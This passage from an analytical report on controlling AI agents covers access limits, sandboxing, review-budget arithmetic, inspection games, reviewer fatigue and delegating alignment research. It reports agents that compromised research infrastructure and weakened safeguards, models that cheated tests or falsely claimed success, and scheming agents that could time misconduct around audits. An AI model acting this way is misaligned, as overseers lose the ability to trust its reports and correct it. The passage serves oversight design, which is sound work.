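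However, this threshold can miss links between agents that work on similar resources. If two agents worked only on finance resources, the greatest possible distance between their actions would be 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, far below the threshold in the example, so no arrow would connect them directly. The analysis could therefore miss an agent that changes bank details and supplies the evidence to another agent that approves the changes. A lower threshold would catch the pair but would add many more arrows to review.

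Parisel presents the theory as a screening tool and has not yet measured how many of its warnings would be useful. The theory does not account for the order or timing of actions, and an arrow means only that influence is possible. It seems most useful for listing combinations that people should examine, and a company would be wise to add every pair in which one agent approves another's requests, however close together they work.

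### What a sandbox adds, and what it costs

All these methods assume that the company knows every way its agent can act. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call this the most demanding assumption behind their scheme, since a tool may contain credentials of its own or keep a token that should have expired. An agent with a command line can also explore the computer it runs on and may find a password that someone left in a file.

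A sandbox makes people less dependent on a complete list of what the agent must not touch, because they put inside it only what the task needs. The sandbox has to isolate both files and network connections. Otherwise, an agent confined to its own folder could still send data out over an open connection, or an agent with no connection could damage the host computer's files. OpenAI has shipped its coding agent, Codex, with network access off by default and edits confined to the folder it is working in. A sandbox also makes mistakes easier to undo, because people can discard the whole environment and start again. However, it won't fully contain the agent if someone has misconfigured it and left a connection open.

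Restricting what an agent can reach also limits the work it can do. It may be unable to install missing software, consult current documentation or check whether its change works on the real system. In Noyan's experiment, the rules against dangerous combinations took away an agent's ability to make web requests, and that alone made 6% of the engineering department's tasks impossible, along with 22% of the security department's and 31% of the data analysts'. The company was fictional, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but security and data work plausibly suffer more than programming does.

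People can recover some of the usefulness an agent loses in a sandbox by supplying copies of data, a store of approved software or a short list of permitted addresses. But copies go out of date, and someone has to monitor each permitted address. Open-world tasks also require the same outside access that could let the agent do harm.

### Roles that consist of access

Restricting an agent's access protects people only to the extent that the agent can do its work without that access, and departments differ widely in how much access their work requires. In Noyan's fictional company, the role limits left agents in the legal department with 16 of the 31 risk points. Agents in engineering and security kept 26, because their work could involve almost any system.

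Granting permissions by task considerably reduces what an agent can reach if each task is narrow. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake on a website does not need to read the customer database, even if its department does. The method helps much less if a single task needs wide access. An agent that investigates a break-in may have to read records from systems that nobody could name in advance. An agent that administers accounts needs the power to change permissions, and unless someone limits that power, the agent could use it to lift its own restrictions.

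Lending such powers for a few minutes at a time shortens the period in which an agent could misuse them, but Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds. If nobody could undo the misuse of a power, they would either forbid the power or require approval for each use. When a role consists mostly of such powers, forbidding them leaves the agent with little of the job, and requiring approval means a person must again take part in almost every step.

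## Budgeting review

Even with narrower access, an agent can take some dangerous actions because its job requires them. People have to check those actions but can rarely check them all, so the third step is to decide how to allocate the audit budget. Auditors, tax authorities and arms inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Much of their arithmetic applies unchanged to AI agents, but their reasoning about punishment is harder to transfer.

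### What a random sample catches

The simplest plan is to review a random share of the agent's actions. Let q be that share, and let d be the chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognises it. People catch a particular harmful action only if the sample includes it and the reviewer recognises it, so the chance is

p = qd

The action escapes with probability 1 − p. If the agent takes m harmful actions, and each escapes independently of the others, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

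1 − (1 − p)^m

If people catch each harmful action with probability p, independently of the others, the agent takes an average of 1/p harmful actions up to and including the first one caught. This is because the agent reaches its nth harmful action uncaught with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1), and adding these probabilities for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 1/p.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and people have time to review 25 of them, so q, the share reviewed, is 5%. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see, then p, the chance of catching any one harmful action, is 4%. If the agent pads fifty expense claims by $20 each, reviewers have about an 87% chance of catching at least one. The first one they catch is, on average, the 25th, by which point the company has lost $500. Most companies could absorb that loss. But if the agent takes a single harmful action that nobody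 can undo, reviewers have only a 4% chance of catching it, and they would catch it only after the damage was done.

A clean review record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent took 73 harmful actions in a month, reviewers would still have about a 5% chance of catching none of them.

These calculations assume that each harmful action has the same, independent chance of being caught. A fixed quota of 25 reviews breaks that assumption slightly, but changes the 87% by only about a percentage point. Shared blind spots matter much more. Suppose d is 0.8 because reviewers always recognise four kinds of harm out of five and never recognise the fifth. If the agent repeats a single kind, and each kind is equally likely, the chance of catching at least one of fifty actions falls to 74%, and it can't rise above 80% however many times the agent repeats the action.

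Harmful actions may also come in clusters. If all fifty harmful actions fall in two of the day's 20 sessions, people who review one whole session of 25 actions have a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Reading whole sessions may still be worthwhile, since a reviewer who sees the context will probably recognise more harmful actions. Finally, the draw has to be unpredictable, because if the agent can tell which actions people will review, q for its harmful actions could be zero.

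### Irreversible actions first

Random sampling wastes most reviews on actions that hardly matter. Suppose 20 of the day's 500 actions are irreversible, and the company holds each one until someone reviews it. The table compares three ways of allocating the review budget, again with d at 0.8.

| Daily reviews | Chance of stopping one irreversible harm | Chance of catching at least one of 50 small harms | Mean small harms up to the first catch |
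|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at random, after the act | None (4% chance of finding it too late) | 87% | 25 |
| All 20 irreversible actions beforehand, 5 others at random | 80% | 34% | 120 |
| All 20 irreversible actions beforehand, 24 others at random | 80% | 87% | 25 |

With the same 25 reviews, the company's chance of stopping an irreversible harm rises from zero to 80%. But it now samples only about 1% of everything else, and it would need 44 reviews a day to restore the old sample. If it can't do that many, the second row is usually the better choice, unless 120 small harms would be worse than one large one.

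Even so, one in five irreversible harms gets past review. A second reviewer would cut that to one in 25, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The plan also relies on correct labels, because an irreversible action mislabeled as reversible goes back to about a 1% chance of being caught.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that examines an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and that can stop the conversation. Because the monitor can miss problems, OpenAI also tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

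### What delay adds

When review comes after the act, the agent keeps working until someone responds. If it takes r harmful actions a day, and people stop it L days after the first action they catch, the expected total is about

1/p + rL

If an agent takes five harmful actions a day, the first one that reviewers catch is on average the 25th, which happens on the fifth day. With a two-day review backlog, the agent takes ten more before reviewers catch it. If the agent works ten times as fast and the company hires enough reviewers to keep sampling 5%, the first one caught is still on average the 25th, but the agent takes 100 more during the same backlog. With a fast agent, shortening the queue can do more good than enlarging the sample.

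Delaying review can also make a reversible action irreversible. If payroll runs monthly, a weekly review of changes to bank details is usually soon enough, but a quarterly review is too late.

Reviewing actions before an agent takes them delays the work. If each of the 20 approvals took half an hour, an agent that could do nothing else while waiting would be idle for ten hours a day.

### False alarms at 100,000 actions a day

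At 100,000 actions a day, a 5% sample would mean 5,000 reviews a day, so software has to choose what people see. It will flag some harmless actions, and when nearly every action is harmless, even a low error rate produces many mistaken flags.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an automated check on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 10,000 actions from employees' real work, a fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked only the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

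At those rates, if ten of 100,000 daily actions were harmful, the first filter would raise about 8,500 false alarms a day. Reviewers would need 425 hours to clear them at three minutes each. The two stages together would flag about eight of the ten harmful actions and raise about 400 false alarms, which would take 20 hours to clear. Only 2% of the flags would point to harmful actions, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time.

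A company that could still review only 25 actions a day would review about one in 16 of the flagged actions. If the other flagged actions went ahead, its chance of catching a particular harmful action would be 0.83 × 25/408 × 0.8, or about 4%. That is 200 times its chance if it reviewed 25 of the 100,000 actions at random, but no better than its chance when it had 500 actions a day and no software.

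Anthropic avoids most of this load by not sending the flags to people. The software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the job. A person is called in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This suits an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it is less suitable for one that might be working against its developers, because that agent gets more attempts before anyone looks. For the most serious actions, it would be safer to alert a person at the first block.

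### When the agent can plan around the inspector

The calculations so far assume that the agent behaves the same way whatever the reviewers do. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, drop that assumption. They model an inspector with limited resources and another party that may break a rule if it expects to get away with it. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

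Ticket inspection is a simple case, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through. A passenger who pays loses the fare. A passenger who doesn't pay loses, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. Dodging stops being worthwhile once

chance of a check = fare ÷ fine

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the operator has to check 5% of passengers to deter fare dodging. If inspectors sometimes miss a dodger, the share of passengers checked (q) has to be higher than 5% for the chance of catching a dodger (p) to reach 5%. In the example of 500 actions, where p is 4%, the penalty would have to be at least 25 times what the agent gained.

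Avenhaus notes that Munich's fares, fines and checks roughly fitted this formula, yet its inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. This was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't purely random.

An inspector with a fixed number of visits also has to decide when to make them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in five days, the other party can see whether it has been used, and that party loses as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/6. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 on the next three days, and to 1 on the last day.

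Once the inspector has used the visit, the other party can break the rule freely. A daily quota of reviews has the same weakness if the agent can tell when it has run out. A company can avoid this by hiding which actions people have reviewed, or by deciding at random, separately for each action, whether to review it. Von Stengel also finds that the best schedule depends only on how many days and inspections remain, not on how many violations have gone unnoticed, which a reviewer cannot know.

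According to von Stengel, an inspector does better by committing to a random schedule in advance, because the other party then obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspector is tempted to skip costly checks when everyone seems to behave, which makes violations worthwhile again. This is a reason for a company to fix the review rate before the agent starts and not let busy staff cut it because reviews found nothing in the last few months.

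### Whether punishment deters an AI system

Inspection games deter violations by making them unprofitable, which works only if the penalty matters to potential violators. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment. A government could then save on policing by letting the chance of conviction fall towards zero and raising the punishment to compensate. Becker acknowledged that people with judicial experience generally thought that the certainty of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. In his model, that would mean that offenders like taking risks.

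Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers cases where one party knows a fact that the other must pay to verify. An insurer, for instance, needs to investigate only customers who claim a loss, because nobody gains by hiding one. Townsend shows that investigating a random sample of claims can be better than investigating all of them, because the threat of investigation keeps customers honest at a lower cost. He assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth.

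The insurance model also assumes that the insurer knows what customers want. A coding agent that wants to look successful may falsely report that its work is finished, so reviewers could safely leave its reports of failure unchecked. An agent that wants to hold back its best work would falsely report failure instead. Reviewers using a control protocol don't know which kind of agent they have, so they have to check a sample of both kinds of report.

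Developers can penalize an AI agent by retraining it, restricting it or shutting it down, though not by fining or imprisoning it. The threat of these penalties deters only an agent that foresees them and wants to avoid them.

Training matches the theory most closely, because a penalty there changes the model directly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against an automated grader with exploitable flaws. They audited some of the answers with better graders and fined those that the first grader had overrated by a wide margin. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, which barely beat having no audits. Becker's reasoning predicts that the two should work equally well if the expected fine is the same. Plausibly, they differed because training responds only to penalties that occur, so a model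 learns little from rare audits.

A penalty that an agent only reads about can backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated only the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions also stated that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, and in Gemini 3 Flash it fell from 100% to 34%. Stating the fine seems to have led these models to treat it as the price of breaking the rule. Economists had seen the same effect at daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The company would have paid this fine, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to a threat against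 itself.

Models respond to explicit incentives. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), they almost always picked the most rewarding report when a table listed the payoffs, but did so much less reliably when they had to infer the payoffs from a description of the audit policy. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most sanctioned agents committed another crime, typically within an hour of game time. The study suggests that a sanction may do little if the agent's instructions stay the same. It adds that courts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents, which is where Becker's reasoning seems safest to apply.

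It is therefore prudent to budget review as if it deterred nothing. On that assumption, the figures for the random sample and for the 20 irreversible actions still hold, since they include only what reviewers find, but harsher penalties cannot make up for fewer checks. Catching a bad action by an AI system is in one respect more useful than catching one by a person, because other copies of the same model may well share the fault and the company can withdraw them all at once.

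Some evidence also supports spending part of the audit budget at random, even when software can pick out suspicious actions. Wang and colleagues found that random audits achieved as much per audit as targeted ones, and saw an early sign that models were adapting to the targeted rule. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* simulates agents that always choose their best option. These agents suppressed information in about 40% of cases when audits depended on a report's content, but reported truthfully in 98% when every report had at least a 10% chance of being audited, whatever it contained.

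### How much people notice

A d of 0.8 is probably far too high for people who approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

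Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not protecting their own systems, so careful staff may do better, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. But if d were 0.136, the plan with 44 daily reviews would stop an irreversible harm only 14% of the time, and its chance of catching at least one of fifty small harms would fall from 87% to 29%.

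Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes human review less reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. Repetition makes both worse. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may need more correction, but people likely also read them more carefully, which is a reason to ask reviewers fewer and larger questions.

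Reviewers' habits also shift over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. As reviewers gained experience, they left 22% fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which Yu and colleagues could not measure, but better code would not by itself explain the longer waits.

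Some users give up on reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Asking for more review can therefore make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people,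 so the percentages mean little, but the simulation shows why a company can't set q without considering its effect on d.

In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues write that it varies with the goal and the field, and that delegators need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. Studies cited in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found that oversight gets worse when one operator watches several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. None of this work provides a ratio that a company could adopt as is.

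Better information can raise d. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Using that evidence to state what the action would do seemed to help further, though the size of the effect was uncertain. Reviewers given the statement also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and a confident but mistaken statement could mislead them.

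*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that review can be overloaded long before anything fails, without anyone noticing, so a company should measure d instead of assuming it. It can add a few imitation requests to the queue, with nothing dangerous behind them, and count how many the reviewers refuse, as Anthropic's researchers did. If reviewers refuse 13.6%, a company that wants to keep p at 4% needs 147 reviews a day instead of 25, and the extra work would probably lower d further. The company would do better to reduce the number of actions that need a reviewer, by narrowing the agent's access or keeping more of the function with people.

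## Delegating contained research

Research is easier than most work to audit on a small budget, because people can keep finished code, experiments and proofs in a sandbox until they have time to examine them. Some results need little human review because a computer can check whether they are correct.

### One project in three steps

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new training method makes models less likely to report unfinished work as finished. It asks an agent to try the method on forty small models and write up the results.

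The company first lists the actions involved. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, sorts their work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing a study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. In this project, people have already decided what to work on. Building and running are good candidates for delegation, because tests can show whether the code works and logs can show whether a run finished. Design and analysis need more attention. A program can confirm that the rate of false reports fell from 20% to 5%, but it can't determine whether the agent's test would recognise a false report that a model worded in an unfamiliar way.

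Setting the agent's access is fairly simple. It needs the small models, a copy of the relevant code, some approved software and a fixed allowance of computing time. It doesn't need the company's most capable model, the code that trains the next one or the software that monitors agents.

However, companies have failed to keep research contained. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that provided isolated training environments, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

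Stricter isolation slows some research down. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in higher-security environments. Over the next week, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. That work may have been less valuable, but the figures don't measure this.

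The last step is to plan the review. If staff have time to repeat four of the forty experiments and choose them at random, they have a 10% chance of including any particular faulty one. They can do better by starting with the experiments that most support the conclusion. If it rests mainly on three, they can repeat all three and choose the fourth at random. The agent may know which experiments matter most, but this helps it little if staff repeat all of them. Staff should write their own test for false reports, since rerunning the agent's code would reproduce any mistake in it.

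### Proofs, code and experiments

Control works best when the task is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, a version for the proof checker Lean followed the next day, and the company published both on October 26.

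A proof in Lean is written in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the results it has already checked. The author's motives don't affect this check. A misaligned model could withhold a proof it had found, but it couldn't pass off a false theorem as true. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but for a hard theorem this usually involves reading far less than the whole proof. The eight days between discovery and publication also did no harm, whereas eight days would be far too long to wait before responding to a break-in.

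Proofs that only people have checked are less reliable than formally verified ones, because a human reader can easily miss a wrong sign that a proof checker would reject. Earlier that month, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

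Most code falls somewhat short of this standard. A test shows that a program gives the right answer in the cases somebody tried, but the program can still fail in others. For some programs, developers can write a precise specification and prove that the code meets it, but few useful research programs have such a specification. A company can still learn a lot by running an agent's code on test cases the agent has never seen.

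Experiments are harder still to check, because a correct measurement can support a wrong conclusion. But people can repeat the measurement and test what else should be true if the conclusion is right. In the example, if the new training method really makes models more honest about unfinished work, it should also help on kinds of tasks that the agent left out of its study.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

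Agents can already do a good deal of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. EconoTimes gives the following figures.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

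The agents' success rates also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success rates since March could partly reflect better choices of task.

In its September account, OpenAI found that people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning work that looks finished but isn't worth much. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra,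 but said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Progress is easiest to see on tasks where success can be measured numerically. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster with the help of a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Anyone can check a participant's result by timing the script and confirming that it still trains the model properly.

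OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, so these figures don't measure safety. An agent could pass and still have used means that nobody approved, or have left a flaw that the classifier missed. The types of work at which agents succeeded most often may even be less safe to delegate. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where a misaligned agent could stay silent about a problem without people noticing. They did worst at code for running models, but people can at least test that code before they install it.

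As agents improve, people intervene less often and so see less of their work. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing that work would have less than three minutes for each hour the agents ran.

### Starting with research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that developers should use this kind of checkable work as a stepping stone. He worries that if AI greatly accelerates the work of making models more capable while people do the safety work by hand, the safety work may not be ready in time. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such a system is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and it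 is no harder, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a system.

The main obstacle Carlsmith considers is evaluation. Developers can train an AI system to do a job well, or improve it by trial and error, only if they can tell when it has succeeded. He divides research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Much ordinary science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, but researchers can settle many disagreements through further experiments or mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they tend to keep disagreeing.

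Some alignment research is experimental, such as measuring how often a model cheats on a task. Deciding which threats matter most, or whether a whole safety strategy makes sense, is largely conceptual. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and do an enormous amount of it, much of it aimed at finding better ways to evaluate the conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could test whether people reach better conclusions after watching AI systems debate a question, or study models' internal workings to learn when their answers can be trusted. Developers could then use the methods that worked to evaluate conceptual research by AI.

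The argument also fits the assumptions behind control. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging research by examining it and judging it by the process that produced it. People do both with a colleague's work, since they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They may have no such reason with an AI system that could be scheming, so they have to rely much more on examining the work, which is easier for experiments and formal results than for philosophy. Carlsmith says the idea of getting safety research from a scheming AI should scare people, and that the first response should be to look for another plan. If a company did it anyway, it would need to verify that the work was good and free of sabotage, get the AI to work at its full ability, and block its other routes to harm. He would want the arrangement to be temporary and to produce enough research to rule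 out scheming in later systems.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the experimental work, plus some conceptual work that people could mostly do themselves, would be enough to build the first trustworthy automated researchers. His plan depends heavily on this. If building them required deep conceptual advances that people needed AI help to make, developers would have to rely on AI judgement before they had good ways to evaluate it.

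### The judgements inside checkable work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that developers can keep the checkable part so separate. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, they set sabotage aside and argue that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is scheming.

The paper calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. The problem is fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For instance, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and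 it took decades of work to change their minds.

Work that looks crisp can contain many such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test situations, interpret what the model does and decide how to present the findings. Most importantly, nobody can directly measure how a more capable model will behave when it has a real chance to do serious harm, which is what the company wants to know. Researchers instead measure something safer and easier, such as honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker model, and then have to judge how much they can infer from it.

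Human researchers make these judgements badly too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. The volume of work puts reviewers under pressure, and some arguments may become too difficult for people to follow. These are mostly predictions, and the paper's examples from current systems are cruder. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are several months old, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many present errors are relatively easy to catch.

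Its most distinctive argument concerns how people combine results. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share mistakes, so ten reassuring studies may be worth much less than they seem. Suppose people begin with a 20% suspicion that the next model is scheming. A study of a model that isn't scheming always finds nothing, and a study of one that is scheming finds nothing half the time. If ten independent studies all find nothing, the remaining chance that the model is scheming is

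0.2 × 0.5^10 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5^10) ≈ 0.024%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would make them find nothing whether or not the model was scheming. The term 0.5^10 then becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10, and the chance that the model is scheming rises a hundredfold, to about 2.5%. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would lower it only to 2.4%. Each of the ten studies could pass a careful review, because the error is in treating them as independent.

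Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep as much of its information as possible. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. This is a proposal for future research. A company that adopted it would have to trust or test the agent's judgement about what to include.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because a company that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone finds the error. Control protocols could reduce this risk if the company keeps the new model under restrictions even after a favourable assessment, since it may then discover a mistake while the damage is still small. But this works only as long as the restrictions can contain the new model, which becomes less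 likely as models become more capable.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that any argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do useful experimental work. They differ mainly over how much human judgement it takes to turn a very large number of experiments into a sound decision. Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that the judgement needed grows with the number of experiments, which weakens Carlsmith's hope that people could supply most of it. His proposal to delegate checkable work first still seems right, because that work carries less risk than the alternatives. It is much less certain that success with checkable work would make the rest safe to delegate.

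One way to find out is to test agents on hard judgements whose answers somebody already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects completed after a model's training cutoff, or questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't. A company could then measure how often its reviewers accept a wrong conclusion, much as it could measure how often they approve a dangerous command.

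### How good the research has to be

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) changes the standard for the research to human performance. Carlsmith describes Clymer's milestone as an AI that people trust to replace human researchers. This suggests a reply to the worry about sloppy research. Human researchers also pursue bad ideas and misread their results, so sloppiness is a reason to prefer them only if the AI's work is worse. An AI research team would have to handle the next stage at least as well as the people it replaced, but it wouldn't have to solve every future alignment problem.

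This reply is strong against anyone who compares AI research with perfect research, but weaker against Bowkis and colleagues, who already compare agents with people and expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. AI papers could look as good to reviewers as human papers and still contain more hidden mistakes. Scale matters too, because a human research community includes people with different training who challenge one another's assumptions, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all share the same assumption.

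A favourable comparison would be a reason to trust the AI, but control protocols are designed to work without that trust. A company with good evidence of this kind might reasonably defer to the agents, but otherwise it still has to check the results it relies on.

### When the result leaves the sandbox

A sandbox contains the work, but its protection stops when people act on the result. Suppose the company in the example believes the agent's finding that the new method cut false reports from 20% to 5%, and trains its next flagship model that way, but the method actually taught the small models to word their false reports so that the agent's test missed them. The company now has a more capable model with a fault it believes it has removed, even though the agent never left its sandbox or broke any rule about its access.

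That model may then help judge whether its successor is safe, as agents do in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. The misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe could therefore begin by accident rather than through sabotage.

It makes sense, then, to review the use of a result separately from the research that produced it. Publishing a finding about small models is usually low-risk, since other researchers can criticise it. Using that finding to change how the company trains its main model is a critical action, and people should first repeat the key experiments and try the method on a model of intermediate size. Even if the company later returns to its old training method, it can't undo what the new model did in the meantime.

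A correct result can also be dangerous. On December 5, 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

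Checking such a result more thoroughly wouldn't make it safer, because a better-verified attack is more useful to a criminal. A proof checker can establish that an attack on a code would work, but somebody has to decide who may read the proof. It helps a great deal here that research can be delayed. The companies had time to warn a government before they announced anything, and both rescheduled their own move to the newer standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

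However, withholding a result may only help for a while. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others with similar models could find some too. The model that made the discovery may also be able to repeat it for another user, so a company has to restrict the model as well as the paper. And an agent with an open network connection could use a weakness before anyone had read its report. Research on a dangerous subject therefore needs stricter isolation than its methods suggest, even if it is purely mathematical.

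### Which research to hand over

Whether control covers a research task depends mostly on whether people can check the result without relying on the agent's claims, and on what happens if they use a wrong or harmful result. The table sorts some common tasks by these two criteria, assuming that the sandbox contains the agent.

| How well control covers it | Research tasks | What people still have to do |
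|---|---|---|
| Well | Writing machine-checked proofs on harmless subjects; making a program faster without changing its output; repeating a published experiment on a small model | Confirm that the statement, test or procedure is the right one |
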